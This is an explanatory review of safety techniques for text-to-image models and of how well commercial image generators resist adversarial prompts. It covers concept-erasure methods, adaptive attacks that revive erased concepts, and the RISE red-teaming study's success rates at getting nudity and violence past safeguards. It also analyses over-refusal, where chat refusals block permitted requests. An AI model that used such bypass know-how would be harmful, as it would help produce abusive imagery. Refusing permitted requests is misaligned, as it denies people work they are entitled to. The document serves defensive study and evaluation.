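ESD trains a model on a concept's name, so other wordings can still bring the concept back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, narrowed this gap with AdvUnlearn, which puts an attacker inside the training loop. At each step, the software looks for an altered prompt that makes the edited model draw the concept again, then trains the model on that prompt. This nests one optimisation problem inside another:

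$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the altered prompt $c'$ restores the concept, and $c'$ must stay close to the concept's name. The erasure loss $\ell_u$ is at first the same as ESD's. The software alternates between the two problems because every change to the weights can change which prompt best restores the concept.

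The table shows the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is measured with UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the edited model's weights. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Version | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73% | 18.2 |
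| ESD with an attacker in the loop | Denoising network | 43% | 26.5 |
| The same, plus harmless prompts | Denoising network | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Adding the attacker lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points but damaged ordinary images. To repair them, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts $\tilde c$:

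$$\ell_u=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Image quality recovered, but the success rate rose again by 21 points. Training the text encoder instead of the denoising network gave a much better compromise.

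The search makes training slow. Each of the 1,000 iterations takes about 79 seconds on one graphics card, so training takes about 22 hours. A cruder search cuts this to about 3.4 hours but raises the attack success rate from 21% to 29%.

A developer can reuse the finished encoder in related models. It lowered attack success from 96% to 16% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper, a customised version of that model.

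AdvUnlearn also protects less well against a different kind of attack, learned embeddings, which restored nudity 39% of the time. For one artist's style and four kinds of object, they succeeded 24% to 48% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Finding and erasing what remains

RECE replaces most of this training with algebra. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) starts from a model edited with UCE and calculates the embedding $c'$ that comes closest to reproducing the erased concept's old signals. In effect, it minimises

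$$\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

over all the cross-attention matrices $W_i$. The problem has an exact solution. RECE erases the embedding it finds, then repeats the calculation on the newly edited model.

The second term penalises large embeddings, which presumably limits how much the next edit disturbs other concepts. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding (1.67, −1.33) fully restored the erased cat. With $\lambda=0.1$, the embedding shrinks to (1.16, −0.84). The edited matrix maps this to (0.69, 0.08), which still retains most of the original cat signal, (1, 0).

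Each round of RECE removes only the embedding it finds, so others can survive. That may be why, in the comparison of erasure methods, learned embeddings revived concepts that RECE had erased far more often than UnlearnDiffAtk did.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first uses repeated adversarial training to find a model's weak points, then erases the unwanted concept in a single round of fine-tuning. The training objective includes related "anchor" concepts, which are meant to limit the damage elsewhere.

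*SuMa* (2025) found that STEREO, unlike AdvUnlearn, withstood attacks using learned embeddings but reduced image quality. SuMa's own method maps the erased concept onto a close neighbour, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports robustness comparable to STEREO's with less loss of image quality, which suggests that some of STEREO's loss is avoidable.

### Moving unsafe prompts to a safe point

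Distorting Embedding Space (DES), the method of Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, retrains only the text encoder. It gives each unsafe prompt a safe target and minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i)\right]+\left[1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0)\right]$$

Here $\tilde u_i$ is the new embedding of an unsafe prompt, $t_i$ is its target, and $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch. The last term moves the embedding of "nudity", $\tilde n$, toward a neutral embedding, $e_0$.

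A separate loss trains the encoder to keep harmless prompts near their original embeddings, even when the nudity direction is added to them. The encoder therefore learns to neutralize that direction as well as to redirect particular prompts.

DES chooses distant safe targets rather than the nearby ones SafeR-CLIP uses, so a small change in wording is less likely to return a prompt to its original meaning. On the same sets of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 1% of the time against DES and 35% against SafeR-CLIP, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

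### The loss that quality scores hide

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether such methods preserve the details of harmless prompts. They used TIFA, which has 4,081 prompts, each with about six questions on the objects, colours, counts, actions and spatial relations in the image. GenEval is a similar test of single objects, pairs, colours and counts.

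The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the average for four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P. SAGE is their own method.

| Method | Attack success | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 59.8% | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
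| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 32.3 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |

DES lowered the TIFA score by 4.7 points, or about three extra errors in every ten images, and AdvUnlearn lowered it by 13.2 points, or about eight extra errors in every ten. The loss from DES is easy to miss on other metrics, because FID improved slightly and the CLIP score fell by only one point.

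The losses were uneven. With DES, accuracy on questions about food fell by 13 points, while accuracy on spatial relations hardly changed. With AdvUnlearn, accuracy fell by 19 points on counting and 18 on activities. This may be partly because AdvUnlearn's training used only 243 harmless prompts, all with the template "a photo of [object]", so the model got little training on anything beyond single objects.

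The case against CLIP score is weaker than the paper's title implies. Across the ten models in the table, CLIP score and TIFA correlate at 0.97, and each CLIP-score point corresponds to about four TIFA points. CLIP score therefore ranks the methods well, but a meaningful loss lowers it only slightly. It does miss uneven damage within a model. For DES, it stayed nearly constant across TIFA's categories, even for the food prompts.

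Longer prompts made the losses larger. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, the unedited model scored 56, SAGE 53, STEREO and DES about 45, and AdvUnlearn 34. Testing a hardened model only on short prompts will underestimate the loss for users who write detailed ones.

### When prompts blur together

Yousaf and colleagues propose that safety training crowds harmless prompts together, so that the generator can no longer tell "two dogs" from "three dogs" as well as before. They measure this with embedding spread, the average squared distance of prompt embeddings from their mean:

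$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Each embedding $z_i$ has length one, so for two prompts the formula simplifies to $(1 - s)/2$, where $s$ is their cosine similarity. If safety training raises $s$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the spread falls from 0.4 to 0.3, or 75% of its original value.

Over the TIFA prompts, DES kept 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn about 71%. The researchers' overlap scores imply that DES kept about 68% of the prompts' nearest neighbours and AdvUnlearn 67%. The neighbour figures are too close to explain why AdvUnlearn did so much worse on TIFA, so the difference in spread is a more likely explanation.

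Within DES, the categories that lost more spread also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86 between the share of spread retained and the TIFA loss. That correlation comes from only 11 categories and doesn't show that crowding caused the errors. Crowding also can't explain every loss, because MACE's TIFA score fell by almost 14 points even though MACE edits the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

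SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) provides somewhat stronger evidence because it changes the spread deliberately. It adds two terms to DES. One applies a penalty whenever the spread falls below its original value $S_0$:

$$\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta)$$

The neighbour term preserves the relative similarities between each harmless prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. The spread term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour term alone raised it to 76.0. Using both gave 75.4 and retained 96% of the spread. These results support the proposed cause, but both terms also generally keep the encoder closer to the original, which could help for other reasons.

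Preserving neighbouring concepts can also restore unsafe associations. With the simplest form of the neighbour term, the Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded 14% of the time. Adding the nudity direction to the embeddings before comparing them reduced this to 3%.

### How far to trust the 1%

SAGE's 1.2% attack success rate comes from fixed lists of adversarial prompts that were not tailored to it. Tailoring can make a large difference. Attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded 0.4% of the time with the same lists, but its developers measured 21% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 39% with learned embeddings. No SAGE results are available for those two attacks.

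Yousaf and colleagues ran one attack with access to the model's weights. It succeeded 1% to 2% of the time against SAGE and 3% to 7% against AdvUnlearn, depending on the judge. The attack searches for wording whose embedding matches that of an unsafe phrase. SAGE has moved the embeddings of such phrases to safe points, so even a perfect match in SAGE's own embedding space might produce a harmless picture. An attack that directly targets the finished image would be a harder test.

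The choice of 15 neighbours also calls for caution. It gave an average attack success of 1.1%, while other values between 5 and 100 gave 1.4% to 4.1% in no clear order. The comparison used prompts drawn from the same attack sets as the main results, so 15 may have performed best partly by chance.

SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on average, and Ring-A-Bell succeeded 31% of the time. TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7, a loss almost four times as large as on version 1.4.

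Covering more kinds of harm also appears to make images match their prompts less closely. After extra training on violence and illegal activity, SAGE let through only 1.4% of I2P prompts on average, but its CLIP score fell to 24.9, a bigger drop than DES had when it lost 4.7 TIFA points.

### Steering away from several harms at once

Long lists of harms weaken safety steering because the directions for different harms partly cancel, as two vectors can illustrate. Suppose that the direction away from sexual content is $(1,0)$ and the direction away from hateful content is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Their average is

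$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1,0)+(-0.6,0.8)\right]=(0.2,0.4)$$

so the combined correction moves the image only 0.2 away from sexual content, not 1. Using the hate direction alone would move it 0.6 toward sexual content.

*When Safety Collides* calls this a harmful conflict. Its retention ratio projects the combined direction $g$ onto the direction for one harm, $g_k$, and divides by the length of $g$:

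$$\frac{g\cdot g_k}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

The ratio in the example is 0.45, but it measures only direction. The combined correction is also shorter, which brings the total loss to 80%. Real steering does not follow this average exactly, because Safe Latent Diffusion puts all the terms into one description and the network returns a single direction for it.

The researchers tested Safe Latent Diffusion on 500 violent prompts as well as the 500 sexual ones. The table shows the share of harmful images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different lists of terms.

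| Terms in the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67% | 53% |
| Matching category only | 3% | 6% |
| Hate only | 72% | 35% |
| Hate and sexual content | 6% | 20% |
| All seven categories | 49% | 14% |

The full list weakened protection against violent images much less than it weakened protection against sexual images. Even sexual terms alone cut the share of violent images from 53% to 26%, so the two directions seem to overlap.

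The evidence that steering away from one harm can increase another is weaker. The rise from 67% to 72% is about the size of the sampling error for 500 prompts. It also disappeared with a more detailed keyword list, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the hate terms barely changed the rate. The dilution from long lists, by contrast, appeared in all of these settings.

The proposed fix, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), compares the prompt's direction with the direction for each harm at every denoising step and steers away from only the closest one. Like AEGIS, which corrects selected attention heads, it improves results by intervening more narrowly. Adding CASG to the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the share of harmful images from 25% to 10% on one benchmark, but only from 13% to 10% on I2P. Image quality stayed the same.

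Having GPT-4o choose the category from the text worked less well than CASG and worsened results on one benchmark. GPT-4o chose once, before generation, whereas CASG can change its choice as the image forms. But CASG needs more computation. With seven categories, the published procedure requires nine noise estimates per step, three times as many as Safe Latent Diffusion. CASG may also struggle with a picture that combines two harms, because it steers away from only one at a time.

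### Repairing a prompt that produced an unsafe image

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developers who can't change the model but can submit prompts and see the images. An image checker examines the first image. If the checker flags it, DiSCO looks for words to add to the prompt, and the user gets an image made from the longer prompt.

To choose the words, a language model proposes additions one token at a time, and the generator makes a quick preview for each. DiSCO scores a preview $x$ by comparing it with safe images $x^+$ and unsafe images $x^-$ that the same system made earlier:

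$$J=(1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(x,x^+)-\lambda\,\overline{\cos}(x,x^-)$$

The bars denote average similarities between CLIP embeddings. The default $\lambda$ of 0.5 weights both parts equally. People label 25 safe and 25 unsafe images in advance for each system.

The method reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8% across four attacks, four generators and four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with existing defences. It worked best when added to another defence. Adding it to RECE, for example, reduced the rate from 12.7% to 4.0%.

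Much of DiSCO's benefit may come from trying again with a longer prompt. In a test on 340 prompts that had all produced unsafe images, 73% of the results were still unsafe after adding random words, compared with 63% after adding words chosen by DiSCO. Random words therefore achieved 27 of the 37 percentage points of improvement. Nearly all the benefit of choosing the words came from avoiding similarity to unsafe images, while similarity to safe images contributed almost nothing by itself.

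Blocking every flagged image would also have been safer, and would have reduced the measured attack success rate to zero, because the same detector, NudeNet, both triggered DiSCO and scored its results. DiSCO's advantage is that a user with an innocent request may get a usable picture instead of a refusal. A service would still need to check the new picture.

Each repair uses 180 previews and takes 72 to 140 seconds. If a service running Stable Diffusion 1.4 had to repair 1% of its requests, the average time per image would rise from about 2.8 to 3.5 seconds, but the affected users would wait more than a minute. The added words can also dominate the picture, and in a few cases they brought in popular cartoon characters such as Minions.

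### Do safety edits change who appears in harmless images?

A safety edit could unintentionally change the mix of people in generated images. Yousaf and colleagues note that even harmless prompts can partly align with the nudity direction. If a model associates women with nudity more than men, removing that direction will change the prompt "a woman" more than "a man". The model might then generate fewer women, or just show them in more clothing.

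Safe Latent Diffusion provides weak evidence that the effects of steering can differ between groups. In the nationality test, nudity fell much further for Japan than for the average country, so steering must have altered many more images for Japan. Those prompts mentioned the human body, though, so the test doesn't show how steering affects a prompt like "a doctor".

AdvUnlearn, SAGE, DiSCO and CASG test safety and image quality, but their measures can't show whether an intervention changes the gender balance of the images. A male doctor and a female doctor match "a doctor" equally well, so replacing one with the other needn't change the CLIP score. TIFA checks only details in the prompt, so it can't check gender when the prompt doesn't specify one. FID might change if the gender balance shifted a lot, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

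The closest evidence is in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which found that erasing a concept has side effects beyond that concept. This makes a demographic shift plausible but doesn't establish its size or direction.

Hardened text encoders might also weaken debiasing. A service that adds "female" to some requests for images of engineers relies on the generator to follow that word. With AdvUnlearn, accuracy on TIFA's questions about attributes fell from 80% to 68%. If the generator's accuracy on gender terms falls similarly, the rewritten prompts will have less effect.

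Developers could test for both problems with little compute. They could generate 500 images of "a doctor" before a safety edit and 500 after, which would be enough to detect a shift of about six percentage points in the share of women, then repeat the test with "a female doctor". The T2ISafety benchmark covers safety and demographic mix, so a single run could measure both on the same model.

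## How well do the safeguards of commercial image generators hold?

In OpenAI's own tests, about 1% of prompts written to defeat its image generators' safeguards produce an unsafe picture that reaches the user. An outside team that could learn from each failed attempt got explicit nudity from 3% to 13% of its prompts on three OpenAI and Google generators, and it succeeded much more often with some other types of content. Both OpenAI and the outside team tested commercial systems with their filters on, unlike most of the experiments on Stable Diffusion.

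### What each layer catches

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, one model can refuse a request before generation. A second model, trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the inputs and the finished picture. It checks uploaded pictures and the prompt together because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can together produce a malicious edit.

These checks also cover dangerous information drawn as a diagram. A bioweapons expert found that, in limited cases, Images 2.0's pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI therefore applies a biological-risk policy to every input and output.

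In April 2026, OpenAI measured how much the prompt checks and the image checks each contributed in Images 2.0. It ran 3,112 adversarial prompts in the standard mode, then ran them repeatedly in thinking mode, where the system reasons about the request before generating an image. An automated grader judged each image ten times and used the consensus.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
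| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

In standard mode, the image check alone would have missed 87 unsafe images, and the prompt check alone would have missed 156. Together they missed 27. The prompt check caught 69% of the images that the image check missed, not far below its 77% rate for all unsafe images. The two checks therefore mostly failed on different images, which is good evidence for using both.

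Thinking mode had almost the same final rate of unsafe images. OpenAI trained it to turn unsafe requests into safe ones, so it generated far fewer unsafe images, but the checks missed a larger share of them, perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone.

### What extra refusals cost

When OpenAI tested 4o image generation in March 2025, letting the chat model refuse requests made the system safer but blocked more permitted requests. The size of this trade-off depended on the test prompts. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the prompt and image filters alone, followed by the figure for the filters with chat refusals.

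| Source of the test prompts | Safe results | Permitted requests served |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers trying to break the system | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Automatically written conversations | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Prompts modelled on real use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

The trade-off was worse on the automatically written conversations, where chat refusals raised safety by only 0.6 percentage points and reduced service to permitted requests by 6.9 points. Chat refusals changed little on prompts modelled on real use, where the filters alone already served nearly every permitted request but let more unsafe images through.

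The share of permitted requests served fell less for erotic content, from 91.2% to 88.4% on 364 human-written conversations, while the share of safe results rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. If OpenAI scored every conversation on both measures, the chat model prevented about three unsafe results and wrongly refused about ten requests.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photographs of children, so it trained a classifier to recognise them and set it to treat doubtful cases as children. The classifier found 97% of the realistic images of children in a test set, but about one in five of the images it labelled that way were not realistic images of children. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own photographs, which is a defensible trade-off given the harm that could result from missing a child.

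Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal also depends on the company's policy. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E generators from depicting any public figure, but it allowed 4o image generation to depict adult public figures. Refusing to draw a president at a desk, which was correct under the old policy, therefore became an error.

OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report over-refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement in safety came from blocking more requests that are permitted.

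### The September 2026 results

In September 2026, OpenAI tested both Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. The table shows the share of adversarial prompts for which an unsafe image got past every check.

| Content | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
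| Extremism | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |
| All | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

None of the differences from Images 2.0 is statistically significant, and some involve very few images. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the fall from 2.56% to zero a difference of one image. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, which would mean that unsafe images fell from four to one.

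The overall percentages fit a test of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. That would mean 51 unsafe images for Images 2.0, 44 for Flare and 34 for Sunburst. OpenAI compared pairs of models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes and tests whether chance could explain the split. The difference between 51 and 34 failures would have been significant if Images 2.0 and Sunburst had both failed on more than about nine of the same prompts. So if these counts are right, the two models failed mostly on different prompts.

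The protection also varied by type of content. Sunburst produced a harmless picture 88% of the time for prompts about hate, but only 10% of the time for sexual prompts, where the system blocked nearly all the rest. A failure in the blocking layers would therefore matter much more for sexual content.

Images 2.0 let through 0.9% in the April card and 1.64% in the September card, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain with samples this large. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, but it may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards in between. Comparisons within one card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards.

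OpenAI has since replaced these models with Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new version that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The September percentages are for the earlier models and may not apply to Images 2.6.

### Why these are not rates of harm in use

Estimating a rate of harm from the 1.09% requires knowing how often people send prompts like the adversarial ones in the test, and OpenAI doesn't publish that. At 4 billion images a week, a 1.09% failure rate would mean about 4,400 unsafe images if one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, and about 436,000 if one in 100 did.

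Even that calculation assumes real adversarial prompts are as hard to stop as the ones in the test. The result also depends on the mix of categories, because the failure rate for wrongdoing was about eight times that for hate. OpenAI also warns that the automated labels may contain errors. If the grader accepts an unsafe picture, it counts as a success for the safeguards.

OpenAI drew the 2025 prompts modelled on real use from across its safety categories, so their 6.8% unsafe rate doesn't measure the share of unsafe images among everything people make either.

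### What an outside search found

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the company White Circle tested commercial generators. They could only submit prompts and look at the results. For nudity, their software used 2,500 image requests per generator to search for approaches that worked, then 1,500 more to apply the best ones. It requested three images for each prompt, and a prompt succeeded if at least one of them broke the rule.

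The tests covered OpenAI's older DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2, and GPT-Image-2, apparently the developer version of Images 2.0. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
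| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The nudity figures are the most reliable because people confirmed each success. The final stage used roughly 500 prompts per generator, so 3.3% is about 16 successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 5%. Another commercial service, Leonardo.ai, produced explicit images for 40% of prompts before the search had finished.

Most of the other figures are estimates. Kharlapenko and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the images, then multiplied the success rate it reported by the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed in a sample. For example, Gemini counted 54.9% of the violence prompts on Nano Banana 2 as successes, and the adjustment reduced this to 20.9%. For hate and suicide on the two newer generators, only one person labelled the sample. People also agreed less about these categories than about nudity, partly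 because the label can depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood.

GPT-Image-2's safeguards were the hardest to bypass for nudity, but not for violence or self-injury. The DALL·E 3 tests for violence and self-injury used prompts written by a different model, so the results don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse.

The researchers used GPT-Image-2's default moderation setting. OpenAI's developer interface also offers a "low" setting, which they found much more permissive. The low setting may refuse fewer harmless requests, but the 3.3% figure doesn't apply to it.

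Kharlapenko and colleagues withheld their successful prompts and unsafe images, and they say they coordinated with the affected companies before publication. Those companies may since have blocked some of the prompts that worked, so the results apply to the products as they were when tested.

### How both results can be true

RISE counts a prompt as successful if at least one of three tries produces an unsafe image, while OpenAI counts one image per prompt in standard mode. If a share $s$ of prompts succeeds under RISE's rule, the share of unsafe images is between $s/3$ (every successful prompt worked once) and $s$ (every successful prompt worked all three times). This conversion makes the two tests' results roughly comparable.

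| Content | OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 | RISE on GPT-Image-2, per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity | 2.1% | 1.1–3.3% |
| Self-harm or self-injury | 1.5% | 3.7–11.2% |
| Violence | 1.9% | 6.4–19.1% |
| Hate | 0.4% | 10.3–31.0% |

The two results agree on nudity. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing OpenAI's average over all categories with the worst results in RISE. For the other categories, the gap is too large to be explained by repeated tries.

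Some of the difference between OpenAI's and RISE's results may come from different rules. OpenAI allows violence in many fictional settings and hateful symbols in educational ones, so RISE's judges may have counted some pictures as unsafe that OpenAI permits. The prompts may also have gone through different safety checks, since OpenAI tested its whole safety system and RISE used the developer interface.

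The remaining difference is what one would expect from an adaptive search. Suppose that prompts come in $n$ kinds, that kind $k$ gets past the safeguards with probability $q_k$, and that it makes up a share $w_k$ of the test. The measured rate is

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,q_k$$

In a fixed test, the developer chooses the shares in advance. An adaptive search moves them toward whatever works.

With 50 kinds of prompt, suppose that one works 30% of the time and the other 49 work 0.5% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each would give

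$$R=\frac{0.30+49\times0.005}{50}\approx 1.09\%$$

An attacker who used only the weak kind would succeed 30% of the time against the same system. Finding it wouldn't take long, because ten tries with each kind, or 500 in all, would produce at least one success with the weak kind 97% of the time. A few other kinds would also succeed by luck, but further tries would soon rule them out.

During the RISE software's search, human reviewers confirmed nudity in images from 5.2% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. When the software stopped searching and used only its best approaches, the rates rose to 13.3%, 9.5% and 3.3%.

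A fixed list of prompts did much worse than RISE on the same products. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 published prompts that another attack, DREAM, had found on Stable Diffusion 1.5. As scored by Gemini, 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. RISE's unadjusted rates, also scored by Gemini, were 24.4% and 5.1%. The counting rules may differ, but allowing three tries per prompt couldn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 24.4%.

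Three older attacks, including SneakyPrompt and PGJ, produced no confirmed nudity on DALL·E 3. A company that tested its product only with published attacks could have concluded that the product was almost secure.

An inaccurate judge can make an attack look more successful than it is. In one run on DALL·E 3, NudeNet scored an attack called RPG-RT as successful for 17 of 33 prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the run with Gemini and found that only 3 of 990 requests had produced a violation.

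NudeNet also misses most explicit images, finding between 5% and 24% of those that people had labelled explicit across four commercial generators. A company that relied on it could therefore miss most of the nudity that its safeguards let through. Gemini found 70% to 91%, but a third to a half of the images it flagged were not explicit, which is why the human check on the nudity figures matters.

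### What the published figures leave out

In March 2025, OpenAI promised to reduce demographic bias with more diverse training examples "in the coming months". Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no test of that bias, so readers can't tell from them whether it fell.

These figures also don't measure how well the system protects photographs of real people. Mindgard, which found the prompt that got violent images out of ChatGPT, had earlier used ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes by swapping in real faces. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but according to a BBC account carried by Capital FM, the researchers showed a new image made by another route. OpenAI's September test puts compromising pictures of real people into "other", along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards, so the 1.64% for Sunburst isn't a deepfake rate.

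RISE provides an outside measure of safety for Google, but the company's two recent model cards still give no figures on who appears in historical scenes. The evidence on Grok is more limited. RISE did not test it, and the Mindgard finding that Axios reported did not include a success rate, so it can't be used to rank Grok against ChatGPT or Gemini. RISE also left out Midjourney because the company offers no public interface suited to controlled tests.
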